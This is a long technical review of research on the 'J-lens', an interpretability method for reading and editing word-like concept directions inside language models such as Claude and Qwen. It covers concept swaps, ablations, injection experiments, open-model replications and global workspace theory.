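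Word lists give a more practical idea of capacity. The model read lists of 80 words, and after each word the researchers counted how many list words were among the top 25 tokens at any layer from 38 to 92. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, however long the list became, as older words dropped out. At a single layer, the count was one or two.

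When all 80 words in a list came from one category, by contrast, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. A single layer's top 25 can't contain 80 words, so a count this high depends on pooling the layers. After "shark" alone, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model was evidently representing the category, which showed up as a large group of related tokens, rather than remembering 80 separate words. When a list switched from animals to colors, the first color displaced most of the animals. As long as the category stayed the same, words persisted long after the model had read them.

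The amount of room also seems to depend on what the model is doing with a concept. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while instructed to think about two other things. When these were two kinds of object, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and one was present at a token, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. When the instruction paired a kind of object with a sum to solve, the two shared a token only 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance. They mostly appeared at different tokens of the copied sentence, so the model could often still do both.

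### What the lens misses

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the logit lens and tuned lens have the same limitation. In a scenario where the model could commit blackmail, the J-lens shows "black", and in a question that depends on photosynthesis it shows "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. Some concepts may not correspond to any small group of tokens, and the lens could miss these even if the model represents each as a single direction.

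Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. In one, the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word without using it. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, then calculated the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. This lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. But the template lens needs a list of words in advance (they used about 12,700), and some words appear in its readouts regardless of the text. It also sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does. This isn't surprising, because both lenses learn from correlations with upcoming text and not from the effects of changing an activation.

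The other extension, the oracle lens, trains a model to propose whole phrases whose directions add up to the activation. Given code with an error, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which was the bug. It takes much more compute because it requires training two additional models. Its phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% above, because the activations were first rescaled so that all directions vary about equally.

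Longer phrases also help show how concepts relate to each other. A J-lens readout leaves this out because it is an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that a spider has eight legs, or that the text mentions eight spiders and something else's legs. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise these concepts into relations or roles, which the lens would not reveal.

Some readouts have no apparent meaning, even in the middle layers. They could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content that the researchers failed to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues describe such readouts as the exception but have not measured how common they are.

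## What changing the J-space does to reports and reasoning

A J-lens readout lists words that an activation could lead a model to say, but it can't show whether the model is using the concepts behind them. If "spider" appears, the model might be reasoning about spiders, or the text might just be about them. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the J-space while the model was running and checked whether its answers changed to match the edit. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and layer numbers are again percentages of the model's depth.

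### Reporting a concept

In the simplest experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model then answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens coordinates of "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, using the method in section 5, the model answered "Rugby" instead. Across 14 categories, they always swapped in an item from outside the model's original ten most likely answers, and it reached the top five in 88% of trials.

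This isn't surprising, because a J-lens vector is constructed to make a word likelier. It is more interesting if the model can report a concept later, when a question calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its activations might contain an implanted thought and asked it to name any it detected. They also wrote the start of its reply, a claim to have detected one. Without any intervention, the model's likeliest answer was "elephant", which was already in the readout at a comma in the question. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the question, the model answered "lightning" instead.

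The model named the injected concept in most trials. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector had not made it say "lightning" at every opportunity. But the researchers had written the claim of detection themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have noticed the injection unprompted.

Reports of injected concepts seem to depend on a small set of attention heads. The researchers picked out the 1% of middle-layer heads whose weights copy J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

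### Comparing the J-space with the rest of the activation

Other directions might carry the same concepts and affect reports just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part made from 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder.

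In a repeat of the naming experiment with each part, the J-space part did far better than the remainder (59% against 5%, as in section 1), despite holding only 6–7% of the variance. In the injection experiment, the J-space part produced nearly as many reports as the J-lens vector, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

The remainder's small effect could still depend on the J-space if later layers detect the concept and write it there. To check, the researchers changed the remainder as before but clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unmodified run at every layer and position. Changing the remainder then had no effect in the naming experiment and almost none in the injection experiment.

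However, this control is weaker than it looks for a naming task. In the last layers, a word's J-lens vector nearly matches the row of the unembedding matrix used to compute the word's score. Holding the coordinate fixed in those layers therefore keeps the score close to its original value, regardless of which pathway carried the concept. The control is more informative when the answer is a different word from the concept, as in the reasoning experiments.

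### Swapping a silent intermediate step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They found similar effects in other kinds of task:

- The model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model's line ended with "the coming fight". After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended with "morning light". The swap therefore changed a word that came before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.
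- When the model had to give the Chinese antonym of "small", the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".
- In a choice between A and B, the researchers told the model whether its last choice had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the readout. Exchanging the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions.

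A systematic test used 50 two-step factual questions, with each replacement concept chosen at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap specified only the new concept, so in these successful trials the model must have had a way to turn that concept into an answer.

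### Was the answer already in the vector?

That last inference fails if the swapped vectors also contain the answers. For example, the J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also swap the numbers, and the model could produce the new answer without using either animal.

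If this were the explanation, any activation containing "spider" would also contain some "8", so swapping 8 for 6 directly should start to work at the same layer as swapping spider for ant. Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers and found that, in the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

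Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might get Paris by adding a "capital city" direction to a general "Frenchness" direction, without ever identifying the country. France and Paris would then share the Frenchness direction, so swapping either one should work about equally well. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely in Sonnet 4.5, but he found some prompts in an open model where the two swaps worked about equally well (section 7).

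### Intermediate concepts found without the lens

The swaps show that J-lens directions can redirect reasoning, but not that they do so better than other directions for the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison with 90 two-step questions. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts to get a vector for that concept without using the J-lens.

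They split this vector into a part made from 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically held 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows the results alongside those of the naming experiment.

| What they swapped | Naming: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
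| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | no effect | 6% |

For two-step questions, the J-space part worked as well as the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on more than a quarter of the questions, but most of that effect disappeared under clamping. Clamping doesn't automatically prevent a change of answer here, because the coordinates it holds fixed belong to the intermediate concept, and the answer is a different word. Most likely, later layers use the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, and the model then works out the answer from there. However, clamping also keeps the original concept in place, which might outweigh and hide a weak direct effect of the remainder.

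### Following a sum through the layers

Arithmetic allows a more demanding test because we can calculate what the answer should be after any change. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". 21 reached the top of the readout at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

The researchers checked this order without using the J-lens. They subtracted the average activation over prompts where the first step gave 21 from the average over prompts where it gave some other number, then added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer at around layer 71 but not at earlier or later layers. The same procedure worked for 42 at around layer 79, and for 49 only near the end of the network. Each number therefore influenced the answer at about the depth where the J-lens first showed it clearly.

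In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped parts of the same sum at every token position over the upper half of the layers.

| Swap | What the rest of the sum would give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | depends on the number | implied answer became likelier, but 49 stayed on top |
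| 17 or 4 for another number | depends on the number | essentially no effect |

Swapping in the number 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. The model must have applied the remaining steps of the sum to the new value, because this result would be hard to explain if the swap had merely pushed the model towards saying a particular number.

In the last row of the table, changing the J-lens coordinates of 17 and 4 had no effect, even though the model clearly used both numbers. It seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. The "2" never appeared in the readout as a number either, apparently because the model had merged it with the multiplication sign into "doubled". When the researchers traced how each part of the activations influenced the output, most of the influence came from parts with no J-lens label.

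The swaps don't explain how the model gets from one intermediate value to the next, even where every value is visible. Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding the algorithm that computes them, and regards the J-lens as a tool for finding variables. Seeing 21 and then 42 shows that the model doubled a number, but not which neurons did it or how.

### One swap for many questions

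If a concept in the J-space is available to whatever computation needs it, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the same swap from France to China led the model to give China's capital, language and continent.

The full test was much less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101, but stronger swaps are more likely to put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

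Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between numbers in none of 48. Swaps between months and between animals accounted for the other 34 successes, and the month swaps worked more often. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the intended new answer often appeared further down its ranking.

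The researchers found that failures were concentrated among concepts that were only weakly present before the swap. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Part of the relationship follows from the swap itself. If c_s and c_t are the amounts of the old and new concepts, the swap adds

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

to the activation. With amounts of 2.0 and 0.5, as in the example in section 5, the first factor is 1.5. With amounts of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.1, and the change is 15 times smaller. When a concept is barely present in the readout, then, a failed swap may only mean that the researchers hardly changed anything.

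The failure on numbers therefore has two possible explanations, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that number tokens sometimes have usable J-lens vectors, at least for computed results in one sum.

A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, *MicroLens* (2026) swapped words at their own position in prompts that asked for an antonym. Exchanging "undue" for "rural" at four times the normal strength made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 (layer numbers, not percentages). At layer 12, the lens didn't yet show either word. By layer 21, later positions had already copied the original word, so the swap no longer mattered.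 For "unfold" and "comfortable", no layer worked, because the lens didn't rank "comfortable" among its top five until layer 23. Swapping at every position, as Gurnee and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem because it also changes what later positions have copied.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

Some computations continue unchanged even when a swap clearly changes the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight passages, each written in a language it never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the accompanying question.

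| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

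Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. But the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks. A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. When the model continued the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the J-space, but swapping it hardly affected the continuation. The model presumably relied on other information about the Spanish text, which the swap left unchanged.

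Even a passing mention can put a word in the readout. In another experiment, the model copied an unrelated sentence after reading a prompt that named a concept. The concept appeared in the J-space on most trials, with or without an instruction to think about it.

Conversely, a model can use information that the readout doesn't show. To break lines of text at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of the number of characters. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages, with three tasks. When it continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, although number words were almost absent from the readout. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never had to say one.

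They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported length changed to 65 (an exact swap would give 66) and the first letter changed to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The unchanged line breaks add little by themselves, because the swap had almost nothing to act on when the numbers were absent. But the model placed line breaks accurately while the numbers were absent, which shows that it can use a character count without representing it in a form the J-lens can read.

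Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. In their account, the J-space carries information that the model has to report or combine with a new operation, while routine operations, such as continuing a text, bypass it.

The same concept can also have different roles at different depths. The model was given 63 short descriptions that each implied a concept, such as France, and was told either to name that concept or to name something else in its category. Removing the concept's J-lens direction from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say the concept under both instructions. Removing it from layers 38–54 had almost no effect when the model was told to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to say the concept when told to name something else. Removing an equal amount along the direction for another concept in the category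 had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to need a word's early J-space representation to deliberately avoid the word, but not to say it.

### Removing the most active directions

Swaps require a known concept to replace, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader test in which they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, whatever those directions represented. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

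The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In ordinary text, the ablation had much less effect on most next-word predictions. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its guesses became more generic.

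The researchers then tested fourteen tasks. Two used the same set of school mathematics problems, and the other twelve fell into two groups.

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; extracting an answer from a passage; classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score well below that of unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | decoding a simple cipher; completing analogies; summarising; trivia questions; two-step questions; translation; writing sonnets |

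This pattern is evidence against general damage, because the same ablation left five tasks almost untouched. But the model can do those five by classifying something, choosing from options or copying from the text, while the damaged tasks usually require words that the prompt doesn't contain. The ablation spared words the model was about to say, but not words it might need several tokens later. Some of the damage to summaries and sonnets may therefore come from removing planned words rather than disrupting reasoning.

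On the mathematics problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, a model has to carry 21 and then 42 from layer to layer without writing them. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21" first, it can use the written 21 at later tokens and doesn't have to keep it in the J-space. Writing out the working probably also helps because the ablation spares the model's most likely next tokens, which include "21" when the model is about to write it. When the model answers directly, 21 is only an intermediate value, so the ablation can remove it.

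Ablation also changed how models write about experience. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 normally use language about sensations and feelings. After the researchers removed ten J-lens directions in layers 38–54, the text stayed coherent but became mechanical and detached, and far fewer responses contained such language, according to a model that graded them. Control changes of the same size had little effect. Ablation had the same effect when the models described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, so the result is poor evidence that the models' accounts of themselves are accurate.

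### Predicting which tasks need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later computation the context calls for. They say they can't yet tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will require this, which makes the distinction between flexible and automatic tasks less useful for predicting the outcome of new experiments. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true by definition.

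Factual recall shows how hard it is to predict which tasks the ablation will impair. The researchers list one-step recall among the automatic tasks, and performance on multiple-choice exam questions survived the ablation. Performance on trivia questions did not, although many of them also seem to need only recall. The difference might lie in how the model retrieves the fact, or only in whether the prompt already contains the correct answer.

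The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose work on consciousness helped inspire the J-space research, suggested an experiment based on a result from conditioning. People can learn to associate two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the connection, but if a second or two separates them, learning requires awareness. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic adapted this for Claude, using word sequences in which the first word determines the last. For instance, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache's analogy predicts this, but a longer gap may also make the task harder, and harder tasks could be more sensitive to any kind of damage.

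## Tests on open-weight models and an unexplained pattern in Qwen

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have to test the J-lens on models with public weights. Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia started early because Anthropic shared a draft of its paper with them. They repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba, and found a pattern that nobody has fully explained. Nanda describes the work in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic published alongside a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache.

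They computed the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens, where Anthropic had used 1,000. They measured effects on the second-to-last layer and left out the first four tokens of each text, whose activations were unusually large.

### What replicated in Qwen 3.6 27B

The researchers wrote new test prompts to suit Qwen's abilities. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the intermediate concept's rank across prompts, so a lens can score well by ranking the concept near the top on some prompts even if it ranks it far down on others. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100, for example, have a harmonic mean of about 2 and an ordinary mean of about 34. They scored swaps by how much more likely the new correct answer became.

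| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Prompts with typos | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Thinking about a concept during another task | moderate success |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | weak positive effect |
| Division of the layers into bands | visible but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
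| Two-step factual questions | ambiguous |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | failed |

Nanda counts word association as a success because the test accepted only one correct word per prompt. He thinks the failures on rhyme and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The failures matter because he had found the same two experiments especially convincing in Claude.

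On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, swaps of the intermediate concept worked from earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that it may have reached answers such as Paris through a general "Frenchness" (section 6) without first identifying the country.

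A test in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) suggests a way to settle this. In one text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu take the internal message about who has the football from the second text, insert it into the first, and ask the model where the football is. If the message has no effect, the model will answer "room". If the message already contained the second text's answer, the model will say "kitchen", and if the model combines "Bill" with the locations in the first text, it will say "hospital". In an ordinary swap, the last two cases give the same answer, so they can't be distinguished.

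He and Wu mainly used a purpose-built model with 6.9 million parameters, which gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases. With the J-lens, swapping "Jeff" for "Bill" after Qwen has read the facts should be enough to test whether it looks up the location. The vectors for both names come from averages over unrelated texts, so neither can contain a location that only this prompt mentions. If the answer changed to "hospital", Qwen must have looked it up.

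### More experiments on the same model

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports eleven kinds of experiment on the same Qwen model, using a lens computed from 1,000 texts. Several results were close to those for Claude.

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: new item in the top five after a swap | 59–88% | 69% |
| Two-step questions: answer follows the swap | 54–70% | 52% |
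| One swap tested on many questions | 40% | 42% |
| Reporting an injected concept | most trials | never |

The 52% success rate doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the two-step questions, because a swap that changed the answer directly would also count as a success.

Nanda and his colleagues found only a weak effect in the naming experiment, but the two groups used different prompts and measures. Their sample of 25 probably isn't the main reason for the weak effect. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) computed a similar lens for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images, using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the pattern was close to its final form with 100. The small sample could still explain why the layer bands looked less clean in Nanda and his colleagues' results.

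The injection experiment failed in Qwen, where no injected concept rose above 173rd in the ranking of possible answers. Llama 70B may behave more like Claude. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting that model's concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder. Llama's answers denied every injection of the remainder, although the injections did affect the model. Similarly, Claude's answers rarely reported the remainder.

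Ablation also did less damage in Qwen than in Sonnet 4.5, where the heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, though the prompts and layers were different. After Wang and Reid removed ten J-lens directions at each position, Qwen still correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got right before. Removing the directions of ten random tokens instead left 97%, so the effect was specific to the active directions.

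Wang and Reid also found that Qwen's readout held an average of only 0.7 words from a list, and they compared this with about 25 for Claude. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because 25 is an estimate of how many J-lens vectors are active at once. Claude's readout held only about six unrelated words from a list. Qwen's figure also rose to 2.0 when they counted the vectors in a sparse sum instead of the highest-ranked tokens. They conclude that Qwen's figure measures what the lens can extract, not how much the model retains.

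Their explanation is that the lens can't detect content that isn't influencing the next token. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they told Qwen to think about a topic while copying a sentence, the topic reached the top five in the readout 38% of the time, compared with 7% without the instruction. Because the lens averages over many texts and later positions, it can detect a concept that has no effect on the next token in the current text.

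Edits based on the lens can also correct a model's mistakes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied Minerva-7B's responses to prompts that take a falsehood for granted. Removing the J-lens direction for the false claim corrected 11 answers, while removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction corrected none. The edit made 3 of 25 responses worse, and the study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them.

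### Model size, looping and training

Wang and Reid mainly studied looped models, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B passes each input through its 48 layers four times. Swapping a concept in the second loop alone changed the answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when the swap covered the second, third and fourth loops. After a swap in the second loop alone, the new answer often rose in the ranking, then fell as later loops recomputed the original answer from the text.

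The model recovered from ablation in the same way, but only when the ablation was narrow. Removing one concept's direction in the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, while removing ten directions there left only 6 of them unchanged. An unchanged answer after ablating a single direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't need the concept.

Ouro also named injected concepts as its first answer 31% of the time, although it is a tenth of Qwen's size. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which required the output of every loop to be readable as words. They compared only three models, which differ in size, design and training, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

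There is some evidence that the lens works less well in small models. In GPT-2 small and medium, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at 33 of 34 layers. That alone doesn't contradict the Claude results, since the same is true in most of Claude's layers. But it also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it is supposed to be good at. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts J-lenses for 36 open models, it is easy to push too hard when making swaps in smaller models, and these swaps work better on fewer layers. Nanda's group fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using only four texts. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly.

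A model may have a concept even if the readout is bad. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, one can change the J-lens readout without changing the model's outputs. This is possible because the Jacobian also measures how the model would respond to activations it never produces on real text.

Less is known about when the J-space forms. Wang and Reid suggest computing the lens at successive points in pretraining. They did test later training by repeating their experiments on a version of Ouro trained on about 8.3 million further examples of mathematics, code, science and chat. Most results changed by only a few percentage points.

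Elie's *J-space, open models* reports experiments on training and model size. An AI ran most of them and wrote nearly all of the page, directed by someone who says they are not an expert, so the findings are best treated as ideas to test. In one experiment, the effect of a small change to a middle layer on the output seemed to level off after about 12 tokens in 128-token texts, but kept fading in 4,096-token texts. If this is right, the short texts used to compute most J-lenses could make the effects of changes to middle layers look more persistent than they are.

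### "What does this mean?"

Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, and a single one can hold a whole phrase, so even a lens limited to single tokens can pick up fairly complex ideas. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four that kept appearing together in the readout: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They call these interpretative meta-tokens because the phrases seem to describe what the model is doing with the text instead of what the text is about.

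The Chinese phrases first appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words look like ordinary prose until the line break suggests a song or a poem. "Song" and "poem" appeared in the readout shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became much less common and the genre appeared earlier in the readout.

A wider search found the phrases on quotations, crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and a string of random characters. They were rare in Wikipedia articles but fairly common in ordinary chat data. They appeared mostly at punctuation and line breaks, where models may summarise the preceding text. It was unclear whether the correct genre usually followed.

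Some of these phrases may appear only because the lens picks up words the model might output later. In Chinese text, people who quote a puzzling sentence may well go on to ask what it means, so the phrases could appear even if they play no part in how Qwen interprets the sentence.

### Steering against the phrases

To test whether the phrases matter, the researchers subtracted their J-lens vectors from the activations, which is steering with a negative strength. They generated 50 responses to each of six prompts, two each for puns, rhyming verse and requests for wordplay. They chose prompts in which the phrases were prominent, without first checking whether steering worked on them.

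Qwen normally responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by explaining the pun on "beat", but with steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Steering also made it end a verse in "eyes" that would otherwise have rhymed with "stays", and give a plain answer about cats as pets to a remark about cats marked "(wordplay)". These examples were hand-picked, but steering also reduced recognition of the context more generally, as judged by a language model.

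Two other interventions, ablating the phrases' directions and steering at any single position, had little effect. Nanda argues that the ablation failed because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. For example, if the true direction t and the lens vector v are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, an activation containing 2t has a component of 1 along v. Ablation subtracts 1 × v, which reduces the component along t from 2 to 1.5 and leaves three-quarters of the concept in place.

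Subtracting 4v would remove all of the concept. But 4v also has a component of about 3.5 at right angles to t, which is larger than the concept and unrelated to it. An imperfect direction can therefore explain why strong steering works when ablation doesn't, but it also makes the steering more likely to disrupt something else.

To guard against this, the researchers used the greatest steering strength at which Qwen stayed coherent on each prompt, and scored only coherent, on-topic responses. In follow-up experiments, steering with random controls in the same way had little or no effect, which makes general damage less likely. However, a model could stay coherent and still get worse at difficult tasks, and spotting a pun is harder than writing about eggs. A stricter control would steer against other phrases that are equally prominent at the same positions.

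The follow-up work also found a case in which the readout pointed to something real even though the J-lens vector had no effect. When Qwen had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the readout. One way to compute the least common multiple is to divide the product of the numbers by their gcd. For 27 and 90, this gives 2,430 / 9 = 270.

Changing the J-lens direction for "gcd" had no effect. The researchers then built a direction for each possible value of the divisor by averaging activations over problems with that value. Replacing 9 with 3 along these directions changed the answer to 810, which is 2,430 / 3. This is much stronger evidence than the steering results for the Chinese phrases, because the researchers could calculate the new answer in advance. An automated search for more tokens of this kind found fewer than they had hoped.

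### Separating the explanations

Nanda's best guess is that the Chinese phrases reflect a real process in which Qwen works out what an ambiguous sentence means. He acknowledges that they might only indicate confusion or be a side effect of that process, and that damage from steering is hard to rule out. The random characters fit the confusion explanation well, since they had no hidden genre to find, but a model might also try to interpret them and fail.

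Patching could separate these explanations better than steering because it uses values that occur naturally. Researchers could run Qwen on the same line of verse with and without the introduction "A poem:". In the run without the introduction, they would then replace the phrases' component with its lower value from the other run, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They could also raise the component in a plain sentence to its level in an ambiguous one.

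| What the phrases reflect | Lowered in an ambiguous sentence | Raised in a plain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A process that finds the intended meaning | Qwen recognises fewer poems and puns | Qwen looks for a second meaning |
| Confusion | recognition stays the same | Qwen more often says the sentence is unclear |
| A side effect | no change | no change |

If neither patch changed anything, the steering results would probably come from damage or from overlap with other directions. Steering at the same strength on tasks that need no interpretation, such as simple factual questions, would help distinguish these two explanations.

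The experiment needs a better direction than the J-lens vector, or a patch might fail for the same reason ablation did. One option is to average the difference in activations between ambiguous sentences and their clarified versions over many genres, so that information about any one genre mostly cancels out. The clarified versions contain extra words, so the ambiguous ones would need an equally long introduction with no information about genre. Another option is the template lens from section 5, which isn't limited to single tokens. Blank has released one for this Qwen model in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

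If lowering the component reduced recognition, the researchers could check whether "poem" also became weaker in later layers. If the phrases help Qwen identify the genre, restoring "poem" in those layers should then bring the rhymes back.

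## Competing accounts of what the J-space is

Changing J-lens directions can redirect a model's reports and some of its reasoning, but researchers disagree about what kind of structure those directions belong to. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe is the basis of conscious thought. Nanda regards the J-space as an approximate view of the model's working memory. More sceptical critics argue that much of this evidence was inevitable because the lens was designed to find directions that affect words.

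### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, first proposed by Bernard Baars, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. A few contents at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the processors. Dehaene and Naccache developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long connections do the broadcasting. On this view, people can describe a conscious thought because the broadcast reaches the processors that produce speech.

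Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role, though in a different architecture. They chose J-lens directions only because the model can put them into words, then found that these directions also carry hidden steps of reasoning (section 6).

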